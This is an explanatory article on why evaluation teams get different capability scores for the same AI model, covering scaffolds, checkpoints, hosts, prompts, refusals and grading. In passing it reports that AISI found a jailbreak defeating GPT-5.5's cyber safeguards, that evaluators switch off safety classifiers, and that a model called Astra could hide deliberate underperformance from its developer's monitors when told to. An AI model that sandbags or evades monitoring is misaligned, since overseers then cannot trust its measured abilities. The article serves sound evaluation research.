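# Why different evaluation teams can find different capabilities in the same AI model

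## What a capability evaluation measures

A capability evaluation tests what an artificial intelligence (AI) model can do under stated conditions, rather than what it tends to do. Developers run these evaluations before releasing a model, regulators and independent laboratories use them to look for dangerous abilities, and companies use them to choose a product. Most of the models tested are large language models, programs that read and write text in tokens (words or pieces of words). The result is usually the percentage of tasks the model got right, which depends on the test conditions as well as the model.

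In late 2025, one AI model received scores of both 42% and 78% on CORE-Bench Hard, a benchmark, or fixed set of tasks with a method for scoring them. For each task, the model receives the code behind a published scientific paper and has to install whatever the code needs, run it, and answer questions about the results. A Princeton University team that maintains the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a public table of such results, reported 42% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. The researcher Nicholas Carlini then ran the same model on the same tasks with different software around it. The HAL team checked his result and confirmed the 78% in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*. The team's leaderboard page, *CORE-Bench Hard*, lists one run for each score. The higher-scoring run cost about $87, compared with more than $150 for the other.

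Neither figure is necessarily a mistake. The HAL team wrote its own software, CORE-Agent, so that it could swap models and compare them on the same terms. Carlini used Claude Code, Anthropic's product for programmers. Correcting grading mistakes raised the 78% to 95%, but those mistakes do not explain the gap between 42% and 78%.

*Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (Wiedmann, Girrbach et al., 2026) uses "model" for the language model alone, which has no memory from one call to the next and no means of acting. A scaffold (also called a "harness") is the software around a model that prompts it, gives it tools and runs its actions in a loop. A model and scaffold together make an agent. So Opus 4.5 is a model, Opus 4.5 inside Claude Code is an agent, and both CORE-Bench scores measure agents. Elicitation is everything an evaluator does to draw out a model's ability, through prompting, tools, scaffolding,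 computing power and sometimes further training. The protocol is all the choices a team makes about how to run and score an evaluation.

### One task from start to finish

Before running a CORE-Bench task, the team chooses a version of the model and a host, normally a company that runs the model and takes requests over the internet. If a developer has released a model for anyone to run, many companies offer copies, and these do not all behave alike. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks independently, compared hosts for several such models and found that some cut answers off well before their advertised length limit.

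Evaluation teams also choose the prompt, the written instructions that surround the task, even for a multiple-choice test. Epoch AI looked at four public implementations of GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, and found that each used a different combination of wording and settings. Their default temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of words is, ranged from 0 to 1.

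CORE-Bench also requires the model to act, so the team picks a scaffold and a set of tools. Most agents then follow much the same loop. The scaffold sends the model the task and the record so far, and the model replies with plain text or a request to use a tool, such as running a command. The scaffold carries out the request, adds the output to the record and sends the longer record back. The loop repeats until the model submits an answer or the budget runs out.

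A budget can be set in tokens, steps, money or time. Wiedmann and colleagues chose time (5, 10 or 20 minutes) because one step in their tasks could be anything from reading a file to retraining a specialist model. The team must also decide how to score broken or unfinished attempts. Wiedmann and colleagues gave no score to attempts that ran out of time, whereas Epoch AI, in its comparison of hosts, retried a failed request up to three times and marked the question wrong if it still failed. These two policies would produce different averages from the same attempts.

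The commands run in an environment, usually a sealed-off virtual computer that has certain software installed and may or may not have internet access. An environment can change even if nobody means to change it. The HAL team had to drop one CORE-Bench task because the task's code downloaded a dataset from a web address that no longer worked.

Grading has more stages than a reader might expect. Krsteski, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Messier*, a collection of results from 30 benchmarks, give a compact notation for it. Call the full record of one attempt, its trajectory, $\tau$. One or more verifiers $v_1,\dots,v_N$ examine it. A verifier may be a script, a comparison with a stored answer, a second language model acting as judge, or a person. Each returns a result $r_i = v_i(\tau)$, and a scoring rule $f$ turns the results into one mark, here 0 or 1:

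$$S = f(r_1,\dots,r_N)$$

An attempt that passes eight out of ten checks gets $S=0$ under a rule that requires all ten, but $S=1$ under a rule that requires only 70% of them.

Verifiers involve judgement too. CORE-Bench accepted any answer inside a 95% prediction interval around the results of three manual runs of each paper's code, to allow for rounding and noise. When all three runs gave exactly the same result, the interval had no width, so the grader marked correct answers wrong if they differed slightly in the last decimal places.

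Finally the team averages. With $J$ tasks and $K$ attempts at each, the plain version is

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J}\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} S_{jk}$$

though a team may instead credit a task if any of the $K$ attempts succeeded, which measures something else.

Evaluators have no settled standard for making these choices. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released a draft guide in January 2026. Its announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, describes consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge". In July, the evaluation bodies of ten governments released the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). For most settings, that guide prescribes no value and instead has evaluators record and justify their choice. It does not cover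 tests of agents.

### The score as a function of its conditions

All of this fits in one line:

$$\text{score} = F(m, a, p, s, b, T, e, g) + \varepsilon$$

Here $m$ is the model version, $a$ the means of access, $p$ the prompt and its settings, $s$ the scaffold with its tools, $b$ the budget, $T$ the set of tasks, $e$ the environment and $g$ the grading, including the rule for averaging. $F$ is the average the team would approach if it repeated this exact protocol many times, and $\varepsilon$ is the chance variation in a particular run.

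Only the first argument identifies the model. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar distinction between a system's "identity conditions", such as its name, version and architecture, and its "operational context", which includes access, settings, tools and budget.

In $F$, the effect of the scaffold depends on the model, so a reader cannot correct for a weak scaffold by adding a constant. On CORE-Bench, switching from CORE-Agent to Claude Code lowered Claude Opus 4.1's score from 51% to 42% and raised the newer Opus 4.5's from 42% to 78%, reversing their order. The HAL team did not know why, but suggested that Anthropic may have tuned its newer models to work with Claude Code, or that CORE-Agent's detailed instructions, useful to weaker models, hindered a stronger one.

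Wiedmann and colleagues measured how test conditions interact. They built four tasks from astrophysics and genomics in which an agent had to judge whether a published specialist model was worth using and, if so, operate it correctly. They ran 432 configurations, which varied the information given to the agent, the handling of its reasoning, the pressure on it to check its answer, the time allowed and the size of the underlying model. Information had the largest effect, ahead of model size. Extra time helped only when the agent had enough information, or a capable enough model, to use it. The ranking of factors warrants some caution because it depends on how much the experimenters varied each one. Information ranged from nothing extra to complete instructions for the task, while the models were three sizes from a single family. This concern applies less to the interaction between time and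 information.

In the same experiment, about 54% of the variance in scores among genuine attempts came from repeating an identical configuration, which gives a rough idea of the size of $\varepsilon$. That figure is for single attempts, and an average over many tasks and repeats would vary less.

"The model's capability" therefore refers to a single number only when the other arguments of $F$ are fixed. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) describes models that look competent under one scaffold and helpless under another, and attributes this to differences in what each scaffold lets the model see and do, "not the capability". That wording is reasonable if "capability" means the whole pattern of results across conditions, which is a real property of the model and does not change when the scaffold does. An evaluation samples that pattern under only one or a few conditions.

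### Comparing models, and finding the most one model can do

Which point to sample depends on the purpose. An evaluator who wants to compare two models holds everything else at some common setting $c$ and reports

$$F(m_1, c) - F(m_2, c)$$

An evaluator who wants to know whether a model could do something dangerous, or whether a task has come within reach of AI at all, keeps the model fixed and searches over the rest:

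$$C(m) = \max_{(p,\,s,\,b)\,\in\,A} F(m, a, p, s, b, T, e, g)$$

where $A$ is the set of prompts, scaffolds and budgets that the evaluator regards as legitimate. The difference between $C(m)$ and the performance a test measured is the elicitation gap. Nobody observes the maximum directly. A search finds the best configuration that somebody tried, so, chance and grading errors aside, its result is a lower bound. And $A$ needs limits, because a prompt that contained the answers would produce a perfect score and no information.

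The HAL team's 42% served to compare models, and Carlini's 78% served to assess the frontier. Epoch AI also recommends a standard scaffold for the first purpose and leading products such as Claude Code for the second. It warns that an evaluator who fits a scaffold to each model can end up tuning it to the test.

The International Network holds that grading should always be the same for every model, but that how strictly to standardise prompts and settings depends on the goal. Testing a model with a poorly suited prompt reveals little about what it could do with a better one.

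Equal conditions are hard to achieve because a scaffold that is identical for two models may suit only one of them. OpenAI made this complaint in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games whose rules the player must work out, and its official scaffold was deliberately generic. It discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves once the record grew long. OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the old moves, as it does in its own products, and its GPT-5.6 Sol model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in the higher figure, and its advice to compare models under the settings it recommends would suit its own models best. The benchmark's maintainers kept the generic scaffold but, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*,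 they now publish two labelled results, one for comparison across developers and one with the developer's own features for managing memory. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the first and 99.9% on the second.

### Reliability and validity

A score can fit its purpose and still be a poor measurement if it lacks reliability or validity. A measurement is reliable if repeating it on the same thing gives the same answer, and valid if it measures what evaluators claim it measures. The Stanford AIMS Lab textbook chapter *Reliability* gives the example of a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high, which is perfectly reliable but still wrong. Validity requires reliability, because a thermometer whose readings vary at random cannot be accurate in any useful sense.

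The chapter puts a number on reliability by splitting up the variance in a table of models and questions:

$$\rho = \frac{V_{\text{model}}}{V_{\text{model}} + V_{\text{item}} + V_{\text{interaction}} + V_{\text{residual}}}$$

Reliability is the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences between models. The rest of the variance comes from some questions being harder than others, from particular models being unusually good or bad at particular questions (for instance, because they memorised them), and from noise in individual answers. A benchmark's reliability therefore depends on which models are being compared. Once the strongest models solve nearly every question, the benchmark can no longer separate them, even if it still ranks weaker models well.

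Whether a gap like the one between 42% and 78% counts as unreliability depends on the claim being made. The Stanford AIMS Lab chapter lists a change of prompt among the sources of unreliability, which makes sense if the claim is about the model in general. If the claim is about Opus 4.5 with CORE-Agent, the Claude Code result is a measurement of a different agent and gives no reason to doubt that the 42% would repeat. However, each agent was run only once, so nobody had shown that it would.

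Repeating an evaluation does not expose an error that is the same on every run. CORE-Bench's grader would have rejected the same correct answers each time, and two teams that shared it would have agreed with each other. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Parra and Xie, 2026) describes two faults of this kind. In one, a fixed scaffold makes the decisions that determine success, so the model gets credit for the scaffold's work. In the other, the grader checks the form of an answer but not whether it is correct.

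A test has construct validity if it measures the concept it claims to measure, and external validity if its results carry over to conditions outside the test. A test can be graded correctly and still lack external validity. For example, the HAL team limited CORE-Bench to code that ran in under 45 minutes and asked about selected results rather than whole papers. The team treated the benchmark as solved at a score of 95%, but said that reproducing real papers might well be harder.

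## Which version of the model is tested, and how it is reached

Two teams that report scores for the same named model may have tested different versions of it, because developers keep several versions under one name. Some come from earlier in training, and only some refuse dangerous requests. Evaluators reach a version over the internet, and faults along the way can alter its answers. In the notation of the previous section, the model version is $m$ and the means of access is $a$.

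### Checkpoints

A checkpoint is a copy of a model saved at some point during training. Developers often give outside evaluators access to a checkpoint before release and then continue training the model, so the evaluators may publish results for a copy that the public never uses.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, received two checkpoints of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. It ran both on The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, from first reconnaissance to full takeover, that AISI estimates would take a person about 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that the first checkpoint finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. That checkpoint never finished Cooling Tower, AISI's other simulated network, which represents an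 industrial site, but it got stuck on the ordinary computing parts rather than the industrial ones.

In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that the newer checkpoint completed one network, The Last Ones, in 6 of 10 attempts and a second, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10. No model had completed Cooling Tower before.

With only ten attempts per checkpoint, a gap of three or more completions of The Last Ones would appear in about a quarter of comparisons even if both checkpoints had the same 45% chance of finishing it. The newer checkpoint also did better on Cooling Tower, so it was probably stronger, but these results are too few to show by how much. AISI concluded that later iterations of the same model can meaningfully change its estimates of what the best models can do.

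The choice of checkpoint also affects comparisons with other models. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, tying with the first Mythos Preview checkpoint and falling behind the second. A reader who sees only the name "Mythos Preview" cannot tell which comparison applies. AISI's study *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) lists a single Mythos Preview in its table of models but explains in the text that the newer checkpoint was used. Without that explanation, the study's results would appear to conflict with AISI's April report.

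Models can change after release too. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the document of test results published at the model's launch, cautions that its figures for older models may come from later versions than the ones OpenAI tested when those models came out. Its figure for GPT-5.6 Sol may therefore differ from the one OpenAI first published, even though OpenAI ran both tests. OpenAI also revises its datasets and graders between launches, so readers cannot assume that a change in the model caused any difference.

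### Reasoning effort

Many recent models write out private reasoning before they answer, and the user can choose how much they write. The same checkpoint can perform quite differently on hard problems depending on this setting, usually called reasoning effort.

Developers do not share a scale for reasoning effort. McFadyen and colleagues ran Anthropic's models at "xhigh" and OpenAI's at "high", and allowed every model up to 16,000 tokens of reasoning per call. They kept these settings fixed to compare successive models from each developer. The settings work well for that comparison, but an Anthropic model at "xhigh" and an OpenAI model at "high" may not have done similar amounts of reasoning.

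The effort setting does not always matter. OpenAI tested Astra on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn 41 known flaws in a web browser's code engine into working attacks. Astra scored 100% even at the lowest effort OpenAI tried, so more reasoning could not raise the score. OpenAI suspects that the score is inflated because Astra had seen some of the flaws in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the intended flaw, recalled a different one by its catalogue number and used that instead. For its hardest cybersecurity tests, however, OpenAI chose the "Ultra" setting and let Astra direct up to 64 subagents, which are other agents that work on parts of the task.

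### Refusals and safety filters

A model can also fail a test because it refuses to do the task. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests and usually add classifiers, separate programs that look for signs of misuse and can block a response. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes a third layer, in which the company looks for abuse after the fact and acts against the people responsible. Some evaluators test the model with all these safeguards in place. Others test it with the classifiers switched off, and a few receive a "helpful-only" version, which lacks the usual refusals.

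Evaluators should leave a model's safeguards on to learn what the public can do with a product, and remove them to learn how dangerous the model would be if the safeguards failed. AISI's cyber tests have the second purpose, so it switches off developers' cyber classifiers to find the most a model can do. OpenAI says AISI disabled the classifiers on GPT-5.6 Sol for the same reason. AISI's *Incident Report* notes that the configurations AISI tested are not commercially available.

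Customers testing a model may not find capabilities that its developer found, as GPT-6 Astra shows. OpenAI's experts asked Astra to find and exploit unknown flaws in a well-protected web browser, without hints. After 29 hours it had a working attack on a build of the browser that, as the experts later found, lacked some of the usual protections. It took another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. The version released to ordinary customers will review code for security problems and repair them, but according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026), it refuses requests such as writing a proof-of-concept exploit. OpenAI is giving the most advanced cyber abilities to a group of testers first. A competent team with an ordinary account could therefore run an exploit-writing test and accurately report a score near zero.

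Even two normal accounts may get different behaviour from the same model. OpenAI trained Astra so that the company can make it refuse a wider range of requests from users flagged as potentially high risk. A research team that sends hundreds of prompts about hacking could plausibly be flagged, and would then be testing a more cautious model than teams that were not.

Developers also change safeguards while evaluators are testing them. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that AISI found a jailbreak, a way around a model's refusals, that worked on every malicious cyber query OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking whether the final version worked. AISI's published finding applies to the safeguards before the update.

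#### How a refusal becomes a wrong answer

Most graders give a refusal no marks, as they would a wrong answer. Astra's result on TroubleshootingBench suggests how much this can lower a score. Scientists wrote the test's 156 questions about laboratory procedures that have gone wrong, using protocols they had used themselves. OpenAI reports a score of 48.44% and a "refusal-adjusted" score of 63.46%.

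The same document explains a similar correction by SecureBio, a nonprofit organisation that tests models for biological risk. SecureBio leaves out the questions a model refuses and calculates the percentage correct among the rest. Suppose there are $n$ questions, of which the model answers $c$ correctly and refuses $r$. Then

$$s_{\text{raw}} = \frac{c}{n}, \qquad s_{\text{adj}} = \frac{c}{n-r}, \qquad \frac{r}{n} = 1 - \frac{s_{\text{raw}}}{s_{\text{adj}}}$$

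If OpenAI made its adjustment in the same way, Astra refused about 24% of the questions.

The adjusted figure is an estimate that assumes Astra would have done as well on the questions it refused as on the ones it answered. The refused questions are presumably the ones that looked most dangerous, and they could be harder or easier than the others. Without refusals, Astra's score would still be 48% if it got all of them wrong, and would be 72% if it got all of them right. This uncertainty does not affect OpenAI's conclusion, because the whole range lies above the company's threshold of 36.4%, the score of an expert at the 80th percentile. It could change the conclusion for a model whose raw score fell just below a threshold.

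A helpful-only version gives a more direct answer because it attempts the questions. For several of the most sensitive biology tests, OpenAI reported results from both versions, and the differences were small. On a test of predicting how well certain coronaviruses enter cells, Astra scored 0.42 and the helpful-only version 0.45. On a test of predicting how mutations change a protein's function, Astra scored 0.40 and the helpful-only version 0.35. Both versions scored below OpenAI's thresholds on both tests. Refusals therefore do not seem to explain Astra's low scores on these tests, although removing refusals also changes the model slightly, which could make it a little better or worse for unrelated reasons.

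SecureBio assessed four configurations of Astra: a pre-release checkpoint, a helpful-only checkpoint and two with safeguards. On one virology test, it reported 57.8% for the pre-release checkpoint, excluding refusals. For a test in which agents rebuild biological AI models from published papers, it used the helpful-only checkpoint, which reached 83% of the published performance. Both numbers appear under the name "Astra", and a second team could fail to reproduce either one just by using the wrong configuration.

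Deliberate underperformance is harder to spot than refusals, which an evaluator can find by reading the model's answers. Astra could hide such underperformance from OpenAI's monitors when testers instructed it to.

### The company that serves the model

In principle, an openly released model is the same whichever company hosts it. Epoch AI tested this by running several such models on GPQA-Diamond and changing only the host. The models included OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B at three levels of reasoning effort, GLM-4.6, Qwen3 235B and two versions of Kimi K2. Epoch AI ran the test four times for each combination and averaged the scores.

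The scores differed between hosts for every model, though by more for some than for others. Epoch AI traced the differences to a variety of faults:

- Some hosts turned requests away because too many had arrived, a problem that mostly affected GLM-4.6 when Epoch AI reached it through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many hosts.
- Some returned empty answers or stopped partway through, even though the answer had not reached the length limit.
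- Others enforced a lower limit than they advertised. GPT-OSS 120B needs more than 32,000 tokens to take the test properly, and Epoch AI had to drop the hosts that did not allow that many.
- Amazon's Bedrock service did not receive the correct reasoning setting from OpenRouter, so GPT-OSS performed the same at low, medium and high effort.
- A few requests ran past the ten-minute time limit, and occasionally a model repeated part of its answer until it ran out of space.

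Epoch AI counted failed requests as wrong answers in this experiment because it wanted to see how much trouble hosts cause. It normally resolves almost all such errors before publishing scores. The experiment therefore exaggerates the difference a careful evaluator would report, at least for faults that produce an error message. When a host ignores a reasoning setting, there is no error message and the answers look normal, so an evaluator could publish a "high effort" score without knowing that the model never received the instruction.

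Small differences between hosts could also be due to chance, because Epoch AI ran GPQA-Diamond only four times to save money, while evaluators usually run it 8 to 32 times. OpenRouter paid for the experiments run on its platform, but Epoch AI kept editorial control and reported several faults involving OpenRouter.

Epoch AI calls the choice of host the biggest source of variation in results, especially for open models. This is plausible for a question-and-answer test like GPQA-Diamond, where different prompts made no statistically significant difference. For agents, however, Epoch AI says in the same article that the scaffold matters most.

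Hosts did noticeably worse with GLM-4.6, then a new model, than with the more established Qwen3. Running a new model often requires new software, and early versions contain bugs that hosts fix over the following weeks. The fault may be in the program that runs the model, the developer's own example code or an outdated template for formatting conversations. How a model is split across processors also affects its results, but only slightly. Independent evaluators want to test a model as soon as it comes out, when hosts are most likely to be running it badly, so a team that waits a month may get a higher score.

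The developer's own service is an obvious reference point, but it often offers weaker data security guarantees than other hosts do. An organisation with secret test questions may not want to send them there. Epoch AI says that in practice evaluators try other hosts until they can reproduce a score they already know, which is slow and expensive. This method doesn't work for a new model if nobody has yet published a reliable score for it.

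### The interface

The evaluator's software sends its requests through an application programming interface (API), which determines the form of each request and the features available. Nearly every provider accepts requests in the format of OpenAI's ChatCompletions API, so an evaluator can write one program and use it to test dozens of models.

Using the standard interface can lower a model's scores. OpenAI reports gains of up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems taken from real software projects, when evaluators use its newer Responses interface. Minimax, another AI developer, reports a gap of 23 percentage points between its own interface and the standard one on tau-bench, in which an agent deals with a simulated customer. Epoch AI cites both figures, but they come from the developers, and each company benefits if customers adopt its interface. Even so, a 23-point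 gap could lead a team using the standard interface to a quite different view of the model than a team using Minimax's own.

One plausible cause is that some interfaces return a model's earlier reasoning to it on the next turn and others discard it, as the official ARC-AGI-3 scaffold did. That would fit the small effects on single questions and the larger ones on long tasks, though neither company's figure isolates the cause. Anthropic accepts requests in the common ChatCompletions format but supports only some of its features that way, so an evaluator who uses this format for every model does not test them all under equal conditions.

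### What published papers report

Evaluators who disagree for any of these reasons can still resolve the disagreement if each says exactly what they tested, but academic papers rarely do this. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) found 112,303 papers on language models dated between January 2022 and April 2026. They used a language model to sort and read the papers, and checked samples of its work against human judgements. Of the papers found, 18,574 measured how well a named model performed on an applied task in areas such as medicine, law, programming and education.

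For each paper, they took the strongest model it had tested and compared it with the strongest one available to the public at the time:

$$\text{gap} = \text{ECI}(\text{best model available on the test date}) - \text{ECI}(\text{best model the paper tested})$$

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from many benchmarks into one scale and sets GPT-5 at 150. Across the 12,668 papers that could be placed on the scale, the median gap was 10.45 points, which is larger than the 7.9 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The gap has been growing by about 4 points a year.

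The size of the gap is less certain than its direction, because most of the papers do not say when testing took place. Gringras and Salahshoor checked the full text of 4,757 papers, and only 877 (18.4%) gave a date. For the others, they assumed that testing took place 180 days before publication, or on the model's release date if that was later. Assuming no delay raises the median gap to 14.84 points, and assuming a one-year delay lowers it to 3.83. Among the 746 papers that gave a date and could be placed on the scale, the median was 3.52. This figure does not depend on assumed dates, but these papers may not be typical. Researchers who report the date may also choose models more carefully, and medical papers are much more likely to give a date than programming papers (28% against 5%).

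Many papers say only that they tested "ChatGPT", a product that has run on a long series of models. Gringras and Salahshoor normally counted "ChatGPT" as GPT-3.5 Turbo. When they instead inferred the model from the date, the median gap fell to 9.01 points. Among 524 papers on models with a reasoning option, only 21.2% said whether reasoning was on. Only 36 of 3,052 papers reported every setting that applied to the model they tested.

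The audit does not support the idea that papers reach negative conclusions about AI because they test weak models. Papers with negative conclusions tested models no further behind the best available one than papers with positive conclusions did (estimated difference −0.29 points, 95% confidence interval −0.79 to 0.20). Gringras and Salahshoor did not repeat any of the experiments, so they cannot say how many conclusions would change with a newer model. They estimated that 52.5% of abstracts state their conclusions about "AI" in general rather than the model tested. Two such papers can appear to contradict each other when one tested a free chatbot in 2023 and the other a reasoning model in 2025, and in most cases a reader could not tell this from the text.

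## Prompts, answer formats and sampling settings

Two teams that test the same version of a model through the same host can still get different answers if they word their questions differently. A language model uses all the text so far to assign a probability to every possible next token. Software picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats this until the answer is complete. Different wording in the question changes the probabilities, and one changed token early on can lead to a different answer.

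The starting text usually has several parts. A system message holds standing instructions, such as "You are a helpful assistant." The evaluator may then add a few solved examples, a technique called few-shot prompting. The question and an instruction about how to answer follow. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) lists five versions of a multiple-choice prompt. One has an instruction to give only the letter of the answer, and the others move the instruction, add three solved examples, request step-by-step reasoning or leave the instruction out. A person would take all five as the same question, but an ordinary model that has to reply with a single letter can't write its working first, while the step-by-step version gives it up to 256 tokens for its working and answer.

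The chance that the software picks token $i$ depends on the raw score the model gives it, $z_i$, and on the temperature, $T$:

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

As the temperature $T$ approaches 0, the software picks the highest-scoring token more often, and at 0 it always does. Suppose a model answers B 60% of the time and C 40% of the time at temperature 1. At 0.5 it would answer B 69% of the time, and at 0 it would always answer B. Lowering the temperature therefore raises the model's expected score on this question if B is right and lowers it if C is right. These gains and losses partly cancel over a whole test, so temperature can change many individual answers without moving the average much.

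### Four templates for GPQA-Diamond

The four GPQA-Diamond implementations that Epoch AI examined belong to public code libraries, whose prompts and default settings are as follows.

| Library | Instruction about the answer | Asks for step-by-step reasoning | System message | Default temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EleutherAI's lm-evaluation-harness | No fixed format | Yes | None | 0 for models reached through an API |
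| OpenAI's simple-evals | Last line must give "Answer:" and the letter | Yes | Depends on the model; none for reasoning models | 0.5 |
| OpenAI's gpt-oss | Final answer must be A, B, C or D | No | None | 1 |
| Groq's openbench | Last line must give "Answer:" and the letter | No | "You are a helpful assistant." | 0.5 |

Simple-evals and openbench use nearly the same prompt wording, but only simple-evals includes an instruction to think step by step. Simple-evals also sends a long system message to Claude 3 Opus and none to reasoning models, so models tested with it do not all get the same prompt. EleutherAI's library has other templates too, so knowing which library a team used may not be enough to tell which prompt a model received.

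Epoch AI tested OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS, at high reasoning effort, on the 198 questions of GPQA-Diamond with different prompts and temperatures. Average scores ranged from 74% to 80%. That range is not statistically significant with so few questions, and repeated runs of a single implementation varied about as much, so the test could easily have missed an effect of two or three points. However, developers' own scores on the benchmark match those from independent runs, which would be surprising if the choice of prompt template mattered much.

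### Formatting and earlier models

Prompts' reputation for causing large swings in scores comes from older models. In 2023, Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, ran a public leaderboard where the LLaMA models scored much lower on MMLU than their developers had reported. MMLU is a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* compares three sets of code for running the test. LLaMA-65B, the largest of the models, scored 63.6% with the original code, 63.7% with Stanford University's HELM and 48.8% with EleutherAI's library.

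The three prompts differed only in details, such as the word "Choices:" before the options. The three implementations also scored answers differently. The original code compared the probabilities of the four letters and took the highest, even if another word was more probable. HELM had the model write an answer and marked it wrong unless it was the correct letter. EleutherAI's code compared the probabilities of the complete answers, letter and text together.

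Hugging Face did not vary the prompt wording separately from the method of reading answers. But the original code and HELM also used slightly different prompts, and their scores were within 2.4 percentage points of each other for all eight models, so wording probably explains little of the 15-point gap. Falcon-40B scored higher than LLaMA-65B with EleutherAI's code but lower with the other two. Contributors later updated EleutherAI's code to match the original.

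Standard prompts reduce this variation but don't always eliminate it. For Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024), the HELM team gave every model the same five examples per subject and, except for Claude, the same prompt.

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, isolated the effect of formatting. They kept the examples and questions fixed and varied details such as capital letters, colons, spaces and the numbering of options. For each of 53 tasks, they drew ten formats at random and calculated

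$$\text{spread} = \max_i m(p_i, D) - \min_i m(p_i, D)$$

where $m(p_i, D)$ is the model's accuracy on dataset $D$ with format $p_i$. The median spread was 7.5 points. The often-quoted maximum of 76 points, for LLaMA-2-13B, is the difference between the best and worst formats on an extreme task. Two teams that each picked a sensible format would usually differ by much less.

Even modest differences can affect a comparison, because a format that suits one model may not suit another. Sclar and colleagues found that if either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led by at least two points with one format, there was a 14% chance that the other would lead by at least two points with a different format. The sensitivity to format persisted with larger models, more examples and training to follow instructions. They did not test any reasoning models.

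More recent papers still report large effects. *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) reports that changing only the separator between examples can shift accuracy by 30 points. On one reading task in *FIN-bench-v2* (2025), a collection of Finnish-language tests, the average score across models ranged from about 37% to 57% depending on the prompt, though on many other tasks the prompt variants gave similar scores. *Format Sensitivity Index* (2026), which analyses 140,000 answers from four models trained to follow instructions, offers a partial explanation. Much of the difference in accuracy arose because the grading software could not find an answer in some outputs, so a model may have been marked wrong on questions it was able to answer.

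### Reasoning models

Reasoning models' scores seem to depend less on the prompt, at least on multiple-choice questions. Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, gave eight of these models 1,037 questions from the Law School Admission Test (LSAT) with three prompts. One was little more than the question, one described the model as an expert instructor and laid out a method, and one demanded only a letter. No model's overall score differed significantly between prompts. A non-significant result can simply mean too little data, so Ku also tested whether the data ruled out a difference of more than two points. For GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, the data ruled this out in every comparison. Shuffling the answer options made no significant difference either.

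These two models scored about 98% or more with every prompt, so a better prompt could hardly have raised their scores, although a bad one could have lowered them. The two smallest models scored 57% and 63% with the plainest prompt, so their scores could have risen or fallen a lot. Their scores did not change significantly, but they were too variable for Ku to rule out a two-point effect.

A short test can also mislead. On a single 77-question exam, one of the small models scored 53% with the plain prompt and 70% with the letter-only prompt, a statistically significant difference. On the 1,037 questions, it scored 63.2% and 62.7% with the same two prompts. A team that ran only the short exam could have wrongly reported a large prompt effect.

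Turning off reasoning lowered GPT-5's score on the larger set by 3.4 points and Claude Opus 4's by 2.5, more than any change of prompt did. This suggests that the prompts mattered so little because a reasoning model works through the problem before it replies, so asking for a single-letter answer restricts only the reply.

Detailed instructions may become a hindrance as models improve. *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore* (Khan, 2025) calls this the "Prompting Inversion". On GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems, Khan compared the bare question, a simple request to think step by step, and a detailed prompt whose rules included a ban on outside common sense. GPT-4o scored 88%, 93% and 97% respectively on 100 problems. GPT-5 scored 94.00%, 96.36% and 94.00% on 1,317 problems, so the detailed prompt did no better than the bare question.

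Khan's examples suggest that GPT-5 took the rules too literally. One problem describes a phone as "two times older" than a phone that is one year old. With the simple prompt, GPT-5 answered that the older phone was two years old, which was the intended answer. With the detailed prompt, it added two years to one and got three.

The evidence that the detailed prompt hurt GPT-5 is stronger than the evidence that it helped GPT-4o. GPT-4o solved only four more problems with the detailed prompt than with the simple one, which could easily be chance. GPT-5 made 79 errors with the detailed prompt and 48 with the simple one, a difference that is harder to dismiss. But Khan ran each problem only once, on one benchmark. The paper also names a version of GPT-5 dated October 2024, ten months before OpenAI released GPT-5, so it is unclear which model the results describe. The HAL team similarly suspected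 that CORE-Agent's detailed instructions held back Claude Opus 4.5, but neither case establishes that detailed prompts generally hold back more capable models.

### When the answer format changes the task

Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, measured the effect of scaffolds and traced much of the largest effect to the answer format. Gringras tested six models on four benchmarks, using direct questions and each of three scaffolds, and analysed 60,112 of the 62,808 responses collected. The benchmarks cover social bias, truthfulness, sycophancy (agreeing with users to please them) and whether a model refuses the right requests. They measure safety behaviour rather than capability, but the answer format could affect multiple-choice capability tests in the same way.

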